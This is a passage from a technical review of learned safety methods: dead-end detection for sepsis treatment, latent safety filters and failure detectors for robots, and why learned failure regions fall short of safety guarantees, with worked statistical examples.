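The rule limits how often each treatment can be used but doesn't identify the best one. If one treatment carries a 10 per cent risk of death and another 60 per cent, the rule permits the worse one up to 40 per cent of the time. Doctors who used it that often would lose 30 per cent of their patients, compared with 10 per cent if they always used the safer one. In a dead end, the limit is zero for every treatment, so no choice of treatment satisfies the rule.

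In theory, Q_R adds no information when every stay ends in death or recovery. The best chance of recovery is 1 minus the lowest chance of death, so Q_R = 1 + Q_D, or 0.3 in the example. In practice, two neural networks estimate the values and make different errors, so DeD raises a flag only when both estimates indicate a poor outcome.

### From records to flags

The records came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and covered 2001 to 2012. Of the 19,611 patients, 1,881 died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour windows and described each window with 44 variables, such as blood pressure and lactate level, filling gaps with values from similar records. They defined 25 treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

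A single window doesn't show whether a patient is improving, so a recurrent neural network compresses all the windows so far, and the treatments given, into 64 numbers. It learns to do this by predicting the next window's measurements. The two value networks take these numbers as the patient's state. Because deaths are rare, the researchers added two steps that ended in death to every training batch of 64 to help the networks learn about them. This also makes treatments look deadlier than they were in the records, so the values aren't exact probabilities.

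DeD gives a treatment a red flag if Q_D is at or below −0.25 and Q_R is at or below 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. DeD decides whether to flag a state by applying the same thresholds to the median value of the 25 treatments.

A red flag therefore requires much less than the definition of a dead end, under which Q_D must be −1 for all 25 treatments. If 13 treatments had an estimated risk of 40 per cent and the other 12 a risk of 5 per cent, DeD would flag the state even though those 12 were fairly safe. Fatemi and colleagues chose the median so that one badly estimated treatment could not decide the result, and they warn against treating red flags as exact dead ends.

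### How many patients had flags

The researchers trained the networks on three quarters of the patients and tested them on a fifth (2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors). The table gives the percentage of patients with a red flag at various times before the end of the record.

| Hours before the end | State flagged, non-survivors | State flagged, survivors | Treatment flagged, non-survivors | Treatment flagged, survivors |
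|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

At any one moment, false alarms are rare. Four hours before the end, about 60 non-survivors and 8 survivors were in red-flagged states. But 78 per cent of the non-survivors had no red flag, and about 60 per cent had no flag of either colour. The thresholds also appear to come from the test patients' own values, which would make the results look somewhat better than they would for new patients.

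Fatemi and colleagues conclude that 2.7 per cent of non-survivors had entered an unavoidable dead end 48 hours before their records ended. The percentages in that row of the table fit a group of 185 non-survivors with long enough records, so 2.7 per cent would be five patients. Being flagged does not prove that these patients' deaths were unavoidable.

False alarms also accumulate over a stay. One analysis covered 74 patients who died and 77 who survived, all with records spanning at least 24 hours before their first red or yellow flag and at least 16 hours after it. This group excludes people who died soon after their first flag, so it understates DeD's overall accuracy, but it includes the patients for whom a warning leaves the most time to act. Persistent flags are more informative. About 33 per cent of non-survivors stayed red for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors.

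### Did the treatment cause the decline?

The estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have helped push patients into dead ends. Better treatments were available at the time, according to the networks' estimates.

But doctors may have raised the doses because the patients were getting worse. Severe illness leads to both stronger treatment and death, which makes the treatment look harmful. This is called confounding. Suppose 200 patients look the same in the records, but half are severely ill in a way only the doctor at the bedside can see.

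| Patients | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 severely ill | 40 of 80 die (50%) | 12 of 20 die (60%) |
| 100 mildly ill | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) |
| All 200 | 41 of 100 die | 20 of 100 die |

The high dose lowers the death rate in both groups but appears twice as deadly overall. DeD would learn a Q_D of about −0.41 for the high dose and −0.20 for the low one, so it would give the better treatment a red flag and the worse one only a yellow flag.

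The networks could separate the two groups if the state included the severity of the illness, so much depends on what the 44 variables leave out. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the groups were not inherently different, because before the first flag survivors and non-survivors had very similar values and similar scores on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. This is weak evidence, because lining patients up at their first flag selects people whose values had not yet crossed the threshold, so those values were bound to be fairly similar. The SOFA scores are more independent, but they don't cover everything that affects survival. The researchers propose adding illnesses from before admission and leave the causal question to later work.

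Survival is also a noisy label for the quality of treatment. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very ill one may die despite the best care (*medR*, 2026).

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, measured how much this can matter in another disease. Using records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients, Rhee trained a policy to choose drugs that prevent blood clots. It appeared to do slightly better than the doctors, by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for differences from that prediction. The advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). An apparently strong result can therefore depend on how ill the patients were to begin with. The policy may still be useful, because the correction may also remove some of a treatment's real effect, about a quarter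 by Rhee's estimate.

Rhee also found that values read directly from the trained networks were 5 to 131 times larger than those from a separate evaluation method. Fatemi and colleagues' claim that better treatments were available rests on values read directly from their networks. Circular evaluation occurs elsewhere in sepsis research. *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (2024) uses a classifier that predicts survival both to help train a treatment policy and to evaluate its decisions. If the classifier wrongly favours a treatment, the policy can learn to choose that treatment and score better for it.

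### What "death" and "whatever is done" cover

In DeD, "death" means the last recorded point before an imminent death, which may be hours or days before the patient dies. The label also covers cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. The paper reproduces chart notes for three patients who died, and all three sets of notes mention limiting or withdrawing treatment.

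Fatemi and colleagues say the notes confirm that dead ends exist. The notes do show that people at the bedside thought recovery unlikely, but if treatment stopped, the record cannot show what would have happened had it continued. DeD may therefore be partly learning to predict when doctors and families tend to give up hope. If hospitals then withdrew treatment from flagged patients, the resulting deaths would seem to confirm the flags. The researchers warn against ever using the method on its own to exclude patients from treatment.

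"Whatever is done" also covers only the 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. It excludes antibiotics and surgery, so a patient whom no dose of fluid can save might still recover if a surgeon drained an abscess. Where doctors never tried one of the 25 combinations in a given state, the networks have to extrapolate its value, and Fatemi and colleagues accept that this probably happens.

The test of DeD on a small grid avoided the problem because it included experiments that hospital records don't contain. A simulated agent could try every move, including moves inside a region that always ended at a "death gate", and DeD identified almost all of that region correctly.

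Fatemi and colleagues prove that the rule limits dangerous treatments if the estimated values are correct or their errors meet certain conditions, but neural networks may not satisfy those conditions. If the true Q_D is −0.8 but the network outputs −0.3, the rule allows the treatment 70 per cent of the time instead of 20.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Two years later, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, presented a more cautious version called DistDeD. Its networks estimate a distribution of outcomes for each treatment. The method then averages only the worst fraction α of that distribution to get the Conditional Value at Risk. It also adds a training penalty to stop the networks from overestimating treatments that rarely appear in the data.

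DistDeD was tested on 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, using one-hour windows. It raised its first warning about 10 hours earlier than DeD on average. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random non-survivor as higher risk than a random survivor, was 0.79, against 0.66 for DeD. The 20 per cent increase in detection reported in the abstract is the relative rise in AUC, not a 20 per cent increase in the number of deaths detected.

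DistDeD also flagged survivors earlier, by a similar amount, so the extra warning time comes at least partly from flagging patients at a lower risk of death. The mathematics also suggests this. The only possible outcomes are death, valued at −1, and survival, valued at 0. If the risk of death p is below α, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes is −p/α. With α = 0.1, a 5 per cent risk gives −0.5, and any risk of 10 per cent or more gives −1, the value of certain death. A threshold of −0.5 would therefore flag exactly the same treatments as DeD with a threshold of −0.05.

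With perfect estimates, then, averaging over the worst outcomes could not improve the ranking of patients. The higher AUC must come from differences in how well the networks learn. Killian and colleagues also tested the two changes separately:

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| DeD | 0.663 |
| DeD with the penalty | 0.769 |
| Outcome distributions without the penalty | 0.774 |
| DistDeD (both) | 0.791 |

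The penalty alone produced more than four fifths of the gain, but it could also worsen the problem with "whatever is done". If doctors use only a few of the 25 treatments in some state, the penalty may lower the values of all the others because they are unfamiliar, which would also lower the median. DistDeD might then flag the state as a dead end because doctors there rarely tried the other treatments.

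### Tests on old records only

Fatemi and colleagues did not test DeD at another hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments it flagged. DistDeD still used records from the same Boston hospital, and they cover 2008 to 2019, which overlaps with the earlier data. In 2023 Killian and colleagues wrote that they were working with clinicians to apply the method, and that it was not ready for immediate use. No published trial appears to have tested whether either method's flags help patients.

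Testing policies only on past data is normal for the field. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained policies on existing records. Of these, 45 used only past data, and only three tested their policies in a prospective trial with people.

Frost and colleagues also show how such tests can mislead when researchers divide records into fixed windows. In real intensive-care data, a blood-sugar measurement and the insulin adjustment that followed it sometimes fell in the same window. In over 70 per cent of these cases, the processed data reversed their order, so the measurement that had prompted the adjustment looked like its result. They then trained policies on data from 30 simulated diabetes patients. With four-hour windows, every policy did worse than the simulated clinician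 who had produced the data, although evaluation on the processed records had predicted large improvements.

Their experiment concerned insulin, not sepsis, but DeD also used four-hour windows. If a patient's blood pressure collapses at one o'clock and a doctor starts vasopressors at two, both events can fall in the same window, and the data then no longer show which came first.

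## Failure classifiers for robots that work from camera images

A robot that works from camera images receives only pixels, and many of the failures it should avoid have no formula. Anyone can see in a picture that sweets have spilled from a bag, but it would be very hard to write down which positions, speeds and folds of the bag lead to a spill. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a classifier on labelled images of such failures, then computed when a robot arm could no longer prevent them. They call the result a latent safety filter.

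### From images of a spill to the moment it becomes unavoidable

The filter relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts the next latent state for any action. The world model trains on recorded images and actions without labels, so it can learn from clumsy, random and failed attempts.

People then label individual images, not whole attempts, as safe or failed. A classifier ℓ learns to give positive scores to safe latent states and negative scores to failed ones by minimising the sum of

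the average of max(δ − ℓ, 0) over the safe images

the average of max(δ + ℓ, 0) over the failed images

The margin δ is positive, which rules out the useless solution ℓ = 0 everywhere that SECURE's loss allowed.

Finally, a reachability computation extends the failure set to the unsafe set. It looks for a value function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

where z is a latent state, z′ is the state that the world model predicts after an action, and the maximum is over all actions. V is the lowest classifier score the robot will meet if it always acts as safely as possible.

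Suppose somebody has just yanked the closed end of an open bag upwards. Nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ is 0.8. But the world model predicts a spill whatever the robot does next, so every next state has a value of −1, and V is −1 too. A moment earlier, ℓ was 0.9 and the robot could still have lowered the bag, reaching a state with a value of 0.7. That earlier state is therefore safe, with a value of 0.7, although yanking the bag from there is unsafe. People only have to label the spills they can see, because the computation identifies the earlier states from which a spill is unavoidable.

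While the robot is working, the filter allows a proposed action only if V is above a threshold in the predicted next state. Otherwise the robot takes the safest action according to the filter's own policy.

Latent states are too large for an exact computation (544 numbers in one of the simulations), so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. To make the learning converge, they add a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

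V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

The discount can hide distant failures. If ℓ is 1 before a spill and −1 after it, a state that is certain to lead to a spill in k steps has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, this is negative only in the last 13 steps. At the real robot's 15 actions per second, a bag that is certain to spill in one second would still have a positive value. Moving γ closer to 1 or raising the threshold gives more warning. Nakamura and colleagues used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 instead of zero, which they say allows for numerical errors and delays.

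### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

They first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle, a task simple enough to compute the true unsafe set. They trained the world model on images from 2,000 recordings of random driving. The filter classified 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states as safe and 2.7 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe. In tests from 250 starting states from which the car could stay safe, the filter's policy kept it safe in 240, compared with 246 for a learned filter that was given the car's exact state, the dynamics and the obstacle.

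In the second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a minimum-distance rule would not have worked. In one failed recording, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, as they began to tip.

The researchers compared the filter with SQRL, an existing method that estimates the risk of future failure and blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen limit.

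| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each method had 50 runs, so the filter reduced failures from 18 to 10. Chance could explain some of that difference, but unlike SQRL, the filter clearly didn't prevent the robot from finishing the task.

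For the test on a real arm, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of the robot with an open bag of Skittles. Of these, 1,000 showed random movements, 150 lifts without a spill, and 150 lifts with one. They labelled the images by hand. They also needed a policy that would spill often, so they trained one on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside.

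Without the seal, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The other spill lost 24 per cent of the bag's contents, whereas unfiltered runs often lost about 85 per cent. A second policy, trained on careful lifts, spilled one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it. These counts leave out runs where the robot failed to grasp the bag, so they don't show whether the filter made grasping harder.

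The researchers then replayed an unsafe lift with other bags. The same filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on an unfamiliar black tablecloth, but not from bags of classic or peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the bags as similar but the world model couldn't predict how the new ones would move. As with the lorry and the van, a region learned with one set of dynamics gave poor protection with another.

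### When the model imagines an escape

A world model can also predict a safe outcome in situations its training data doesn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden rectangle in the training data. When the car entered the rectangle, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place outside. A safety filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

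Taking the maximum over actions makes such errors more damaging, because a state where failure is certain will look safe if the model wrongly predicts that even one action avoids it. If the model has an independent 2 per cent chance of making this error for each of 20 actions, the state has a 33 per cent chance of looking safe.

The failure classifier can't correct this because the imagined state looks like an ordinary safe one, so Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty about the step that leads to it. They train several networks that each predict the same next latent state as a bell curve rather than a single point. The networks' disagreement, u, is the entropy of the combined curves minus the average entropy of the individual ones. It is large when the networks predict narrow curves in different places, and small when they predict similar wide curves, as they do if an outcome is random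 in a familiar way.

The uncertainty-aware filter replaces the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(c − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and c is the highest acceptable disagreement. A step with u above c counts as a failure even if the predicted image looks harmless. The reachability computation then steers the robot away from states that would force it into unfamiliar territory, as well as those that lead to known failures.

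The filter's accuracy depends heavily on c. In a test where the car's training data contained no failures, Seo and colleagues set c from recordings held back from training. With that value, the filter recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states and 93 per cent of the safe ones. When they raised c by 0.3, it recognised only 43 per cent of the unsafe states. When they instead lowered c by 0.3 from the original value, it recognised 85 per cent of the safe states.

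In a harder simulation, the filters can be compared by the evidence each one used. A robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each figure comes from 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter avoided | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
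| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Anything unfamiliar, after training on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar steps | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

A filter that used only labelled failures worked about as well as one that used only successes and treated unfamiliar steps as dangerous. Using both reduced failures by about a third compared with using labelled failures alone, but the filter intervened much more often. A version that did not separate ordinary randomness from lack of knowledge failed slightly less often, in 18 per cent of runs, but ran out of time in 28 per cent.

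Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They had 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had brought down the tower, the tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the original one. They don't claim a formal guarantee, partly because a prediction can be familiar and still wrong. All the networks learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake.

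*When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses prediction errors that appear while the robot is working. Its filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from what the robot then observes, and uses the recent errors to build a set of states the robot may reach. It evaluates an action by the lowest V in that set. If the predicted state has a V of 0.5 but the set includes states with a V of −0.1, the filter rejects the action. As the errors grow, the set widens and the filter becomes more conservative.

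Making a filter more cautious does not help if the latent state omits the information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones. Suppose a robot tilts 100 opaque cups, half of them full, and full and empty cups look the same in the camera images. No threshold can separate the two groups, so the filter must either allow every movement, including 50 that cause spills, or block every movement, including 50 that are harmless. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures the resulting errors for three designs: training a classifier on a finished world model, using the safety labels while training the world model itself, and adding a separate image encoder trained only on the labels.

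### Alarms for large robot policies

Failure detectors have a simpler job than safety filters. They raise an alarm so that the robot can stop or a person can take over, but do not choose a safer action. Some are designed for vision-language-action models, which are large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these policies succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30 to 60 per cent of attempts at new ones.

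In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful demonstrations, because they argue that failures are too varied to collect in advance. For example, one policy for putting a square part on a peg sometimes dropped the part early or late, sometimes left it tilted in various ways, and sometimes never picked it up. In the best version of the detector, a network learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. The failure score is the squared length of the network's output, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations.

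The SAFE paper presents a failure detector that learns from both successful and failed runs. Its input is the robot policy's internal activations, which often differ between runs that are going well and those going badly. In one version, a small network outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the failure score is the sum of these numbers so far.

SAFE needs only one label per run. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one, so states that occur in both kinds of run are pushed in both directions. Prabhakar and Billard's method has the same conflict and resolves it with slack variables. SAFE has none, so its score for a shared state depends on how often each kind of run passes through that state.

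### How a conformal threshold works

Both detectors trigger an alarm when their score exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction, which Seo and colleagues also use to choose c. Conformal prediction needs successful runs that were not used to train the detector.

Suppose there are 99 such runs. We record the highest score in each and use the 95th smallest of these peaks as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent.

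That figure is an average over possible calibration sets. Any one set of 99 runs can by chance give a threshold that is too low or too high, so in nine cases out of ten the actual false-alarm rate will be between about 2 and 9 per cent.

FAIL-Detect and SAFE let the threshold vary over time, because a score that is normal while the robot grips may be unusual while it waits. The ranking then uses how far each run's score rises above the typical score at that moment, but the argument is the same.

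The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. The calibration set contains no failures, so it provides no evidence about how high their scores will be. A detector that gave each run a random score would satisfy the guarantee but catch only 5 per cent of failures.

A small calibration set weakens even the bound on false alarms. The ranking rule needs at least 19 runs to guarantee a 5 per cent limit, but in several hardware tests Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 18 runs to set the width of the threshold band. With 13 runs, even a threshold at the highest peak guarantees only a false alarm rate below 1 in 14, or about 7 per cent.

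### Detection rates, false alarms and new tasks

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm, was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robots. Each figure is an average across tasks of the best result from several ways of computing the score. A user who had to choose one of these ways in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

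A detector with a balanced accuracy of 76 per cent can still miss many failures. If it raised an alarm on exactly 5 per cent of successful runs, it would catch 57 per cent of failures. For a policy that fails in one run out of ten, 1,000 runs would then produce 57 correct alarms, 45 false alarms and 43 missed failures.

With the best scores, the alarm came, on average, before a successful run would have finished. In the examples shown, it often came when something visibly went wrong, such as a part slipping from the gripper or a fold failing. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from continuing a failed run, but it comes too late to save a fragile object.

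False alarms increased when conditions changed. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and in the cleaning task they used a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds calibrated under the original conditions, most scoring methods performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone has to notice the change and collect those runs. Xu and colleagues add that many of the successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures.

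*SAFE* includes a larger test on unseen tasks, which were left out of both training and calibration. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing. LogpZO is FAIL-Detect's best scoring method.

| Policy and setting | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | LogpZO, seen tasks | LogpZO, unseen tasks |
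|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 72.7 | 73.5 | 61.6 | 52.9 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 90.1 | 80.4 | 91.5 | 83.1 |
| π0, simulated (LIBERO) | 73.5 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| π0, simulated (SimplerEnv) | 89.5 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 74.7 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 86.8 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 52.2 |

SAFE was clearly better than LogpZO on unseen tasks in three of the five settings. But this comparison can't show how much the failed runs contributed, because LogpZO used them too. The researchers trained one LogpZO model on successes and another on failures, applied both to the policy's internal activations and subtracted one score from the other. They did not test SAFE without failures or FAIL-Detect in its original form.

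SAFE's figure fell from 86.8 on seen tasks to 64.2 on unseen ones in the real-robot tests, which are the most relevant to everyday use. The data covered 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The researchers suggest that the figure fell because failures in such different tasks have too little in common.

The conformal bound on false alarms was also less reliable on new tasks, because successes at one task may not resemble successes at another. SAFE's false-alarm rate on unseen tasks exceeded the chosen limit in three of the five settings.

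SAFE often gave warnings earlier than a person watching the recordings did. In one simulated setting, it detected 40 per cent of the failures after the first step, with a nominal false-alarm limit of 15 per cent. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these detections can't have been based on a mistake in the movement. They may have been based on a difficult scene or a task at which the policy often fails. Such early warnings are useful for deciding whether to let the robot start, but they don't identify what it should avoid doing.

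Some of the failures were not dangerous. The simulator marked a run as failed if the robot had not finished by the time limit, and a person watching sometimes saw nothing wrong until the end. In one benchmark, failed runs were always longer than successful ones, so a detector could have separated them perfectly just by counting steps. SAFE therefore compared all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run.

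*FailureSpot* (2026) focuses on when a failure begins. The researchers reviewed recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. They use these marks to judge whether an alarm comes at the right time, which a single label for the whole run can't show. The alarm threshold still comes from successful runs of tasks seen in training.

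*SAFECAST* (2026) builds on detectors like SAFE and tests whether training and calibrating them with altered examples makes them more reliable when conditions change. This could help with changes like the green towel if the alterations resemble them, but someone has to anticipate which changes to include.

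## Why a learned failure region is not a safety guarantee

Most of the methods described so far reduced failures in tests, but few come with a proof. The table lists the main cases, what each guarantees, and under which assumptions.

| Method | Labels needed | What it learns | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut method | Failed attempts only | Distribution over motions | Nothing about safety |
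| IRLF | Success or failure, per attempt | Reward function | Nothing about safety |
| Ergodic imitation | Success or failure, per attempt | Map of time spent in each region | Shares of time approach the map, given unlimited time |
| Barrier function with slack variables | Success or failure, per attempt | Barrier function | Nothing proved |
| SECURE | Individual near-dangerous states | Barrier function | Nothing proved |
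| Yu and colleagues' barrier function | Moments of collision | Barrier function | Nothing proved |
| Shortcut method on a grid | Safe demonstrations only | Forbidden cells | Every cell marked as forbidden really is, if the dynamics and costs are known and the experts are close to optimal |
| Inverse constraint learning | Safe demonstrations only | States the expert never visits | These are the unsafe set, if the expert visits every safe state and the worst disturbances occur |
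| Asymmetric robot navigation | Success or collision, with the time of each collision | Value functions and a policy | Nothing proved |
| Dead-end Discovery | Death or recovery, per patient | Two value functions | A limit on dangerous treatments, if the value estimates are accurate enough |
| Latent safety filter | Safe or failed, per image | Classifier and value function | No failures, if the world model, classifier and value function are all exact |
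| FAIL-Detect | Successful runs only | Failure score and alarm threshold | A limit on false alarms, if new runs resemble the calibration runs |

Even among the guarantees that have been proved, most do not rule out failure. For example, the cells that the shortcut method marks are provably forbidden, but unmarked cells may also be unsafe.

### Failures nobody has recorded

A learned failure region contains dangers found in the data, but states outside it are not known to be safe. Prabhakar and Billard write that their method can provide "safety guarantees for encountered failure states", but a robot may also fail in a state that nobody has encountered.

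The form of their function shows what happens far from the data. It is a sum of bell-shaped bumps plus a constant b:

h(x) = b + Σ θ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/(2σ²))

Here x_i is the centre of a bump, θ_i its height and σ its width. At a distance of 5σ, a bump has fallen to less than a hundred-thousandth of its height, so h is practically equal to b. The filter then treats an unvisited corridor as safe if b is positive, even if it contains a staircase, and as unsafe if b is negative, even if it is empty. In both cases, b was fitted to data from elsewhere.

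The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough figure for the share of future failures that will be of kinds not yet recorded. It divides the number of failures whose kind has occurred only once by the total number of recorded failures. Suppose the developers of a wheelchair have recorded 50 failures. Forty are of kinds that occurred at least twice, such as clipping a door frame, and ten are one-offs, such as catching a wheel on a cable. The estimate is that 10/50, or about 20 per cent, of future failures will be of new kinds. This works because, if each failure is removed from the records in turn, only the ten one-offs have no failure of the same kind among the other 49.

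Even a filter that prevented every recorded kind of failure would therefore leave about a fifth of the failures. A wheelchair that failed on 1 trip in 100 without the filter would still fail on about 1 in 500 with it, each time in a way its developers had not seen. The estimate depends on how finely people divide failures into kinds. It also assumes that future conditions resemble past ones, so records from a building without stairs can't be used to estimate the risk in one that has them.

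This problem affects every method that learns what to avoid from recorded failures, including the Donut method, IRLF and the original latent safety filter. The alternative is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe, as Lee and colleagues do, but the robot then gives up many harmless options. Seo and colleagues' filter intervened much more often when it used this rule.

### When avoiding the failure itself is too late

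A learned region can match the failure set perfectly and still give no protection, as in the example of the braking car. Robey and colleagues therefore distinguish the set of states that obey a written safety rule from the smaller set that a controller can keep the system inside.

Their simulation of two aircraft illustrates the difference. The aircraft must stay at least 0.5 units apart, but they cannot fly slower than 0.1 units per second or turn faster than 1 radian per second. Suppose they are 0.55 units apart and flying straight at each other at minimum speed. They obey the rule now but will break it in about a quarter of a second, because each can turn only 14 degrees in that time, which is too little to avoid it.

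A classifier that learned only to recognise when the aircraft are too close would label this state safe. Robey and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier method that used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to sort states into safe and unsafe. Training did not ensure that the system had an available action that could keep it inside the region the classifier marked as safe.

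The problem also affects the shortcut method if it learns forbidden positions without accounting for speed, SECURE if people mark distances from a stationary robot, and FAIL-Detect when its alarm comes late. Dead-end Discovery and the latent safety filter estimate when failure becomes unavoidable, but their estimates rely on learned values or predictions.

### Boundaries in the wrong place

Labeling whole attempts as successful or failed can also misplace the boundary. In Prabhakar and Billard's simulation, the obstacle had a radius of 0.1, yet the learned function also rated an area about 0.35 from the obstacle's edge as less safe. They explain that too few safe demonstrations passed through this area and that some of its states appeared only in failures.

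More data of the same kind may not correct such errors. Suppose novices practise on the left side of a room and experts demonstrate on the right. Nearly all the failures then pass through the left side, so a method that relies on whole-attempt labels will tend to treat it as dangerous, even with many more attempts.

IRLF, ergodic imitation and SAFE all use labels of this kind. Yu and colleagues' collision labels and Nakamura and colleagues' image labels are less ambiguous, but they take more work to collect unless a simulator can record them automatically.

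### A new policy goes to different places

A method's accuracy on the demonstrators' data may not carry over to a policy that behaves differently. Suppose a learned region is correct everywhere except in a narrow passage, where it misclassifies half the states. If the demonstrators spent 1 per cent of their time there, the error rate on their data is 0.5 per cent. If a new policy uses the passage as a shortcut and spends 20 per cent of its time there, the error rate rises to 10 per cent.

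Training can steer a policy towards these errors. A policy that maximises its reward while avoiding the learned region can earn more by taking any dangerous shortcut that the region omits. A safety filter can have a similar effect even when the policy stays the same, because its replacement actions lead to states that the policy alone would not have reached.

Wang and colleagues' policy and Dead-end Discovery both have to extrapolate beyond their data. Vishwakarma and colleagues reduce the problem by training their function on states the learner itself visits, but this requires the learner to visit dangerous states.

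### Small errors over many decisions

A filter makes a new decision at every time step, so even a low error rate can matter. Suppose it wrongly allows a dangerous action in 0.1 per cent of decisions, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

or about 63 per cent. The robot in SECURE's experiments received five commands per second, and at that rate 1,000 decisions take 3 minutes and 20 seconds. To keep the chance of an error below 1 per cent over an eight-hour day, the filter could make at most about one error in 14 million decisions.

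A real filter's errors are rarely independent, because consecutive states are similar and the filter tends to be right or wrong about several in a row. If errors came in blocks of 50, the 1,000 decisions would behave like 20 independent ones, and the chance of at least one error would be only 2 per cent. But each block of errors would last ten seconds, and the filter would probably repeat it whenever the robot returned to the same place.

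None of the learned filters guarantees safety. The latent safety filter classified 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states in its car simulation as safe. If these errors were spread evenly and a policy headed for 50 unrelated unsafe states, the filter would have about a 51 per cent chance of missing at least one.

### What a clean test record shows

If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A clean record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate for which this probability is below 5 per cent. The highest rate it leaves open is

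p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives the earlier figures of 26 per cent for ten clean runs and about 1 per cent for 300. When n is large, p is close to 3/n, so it takes about 30,000 clean runs to show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 runs.

Many of the real-robot tests in the earlier sections ran each method only 10 to 50 times. So few runs can show that a method is much better than the alternative, but not that it rarely fails.

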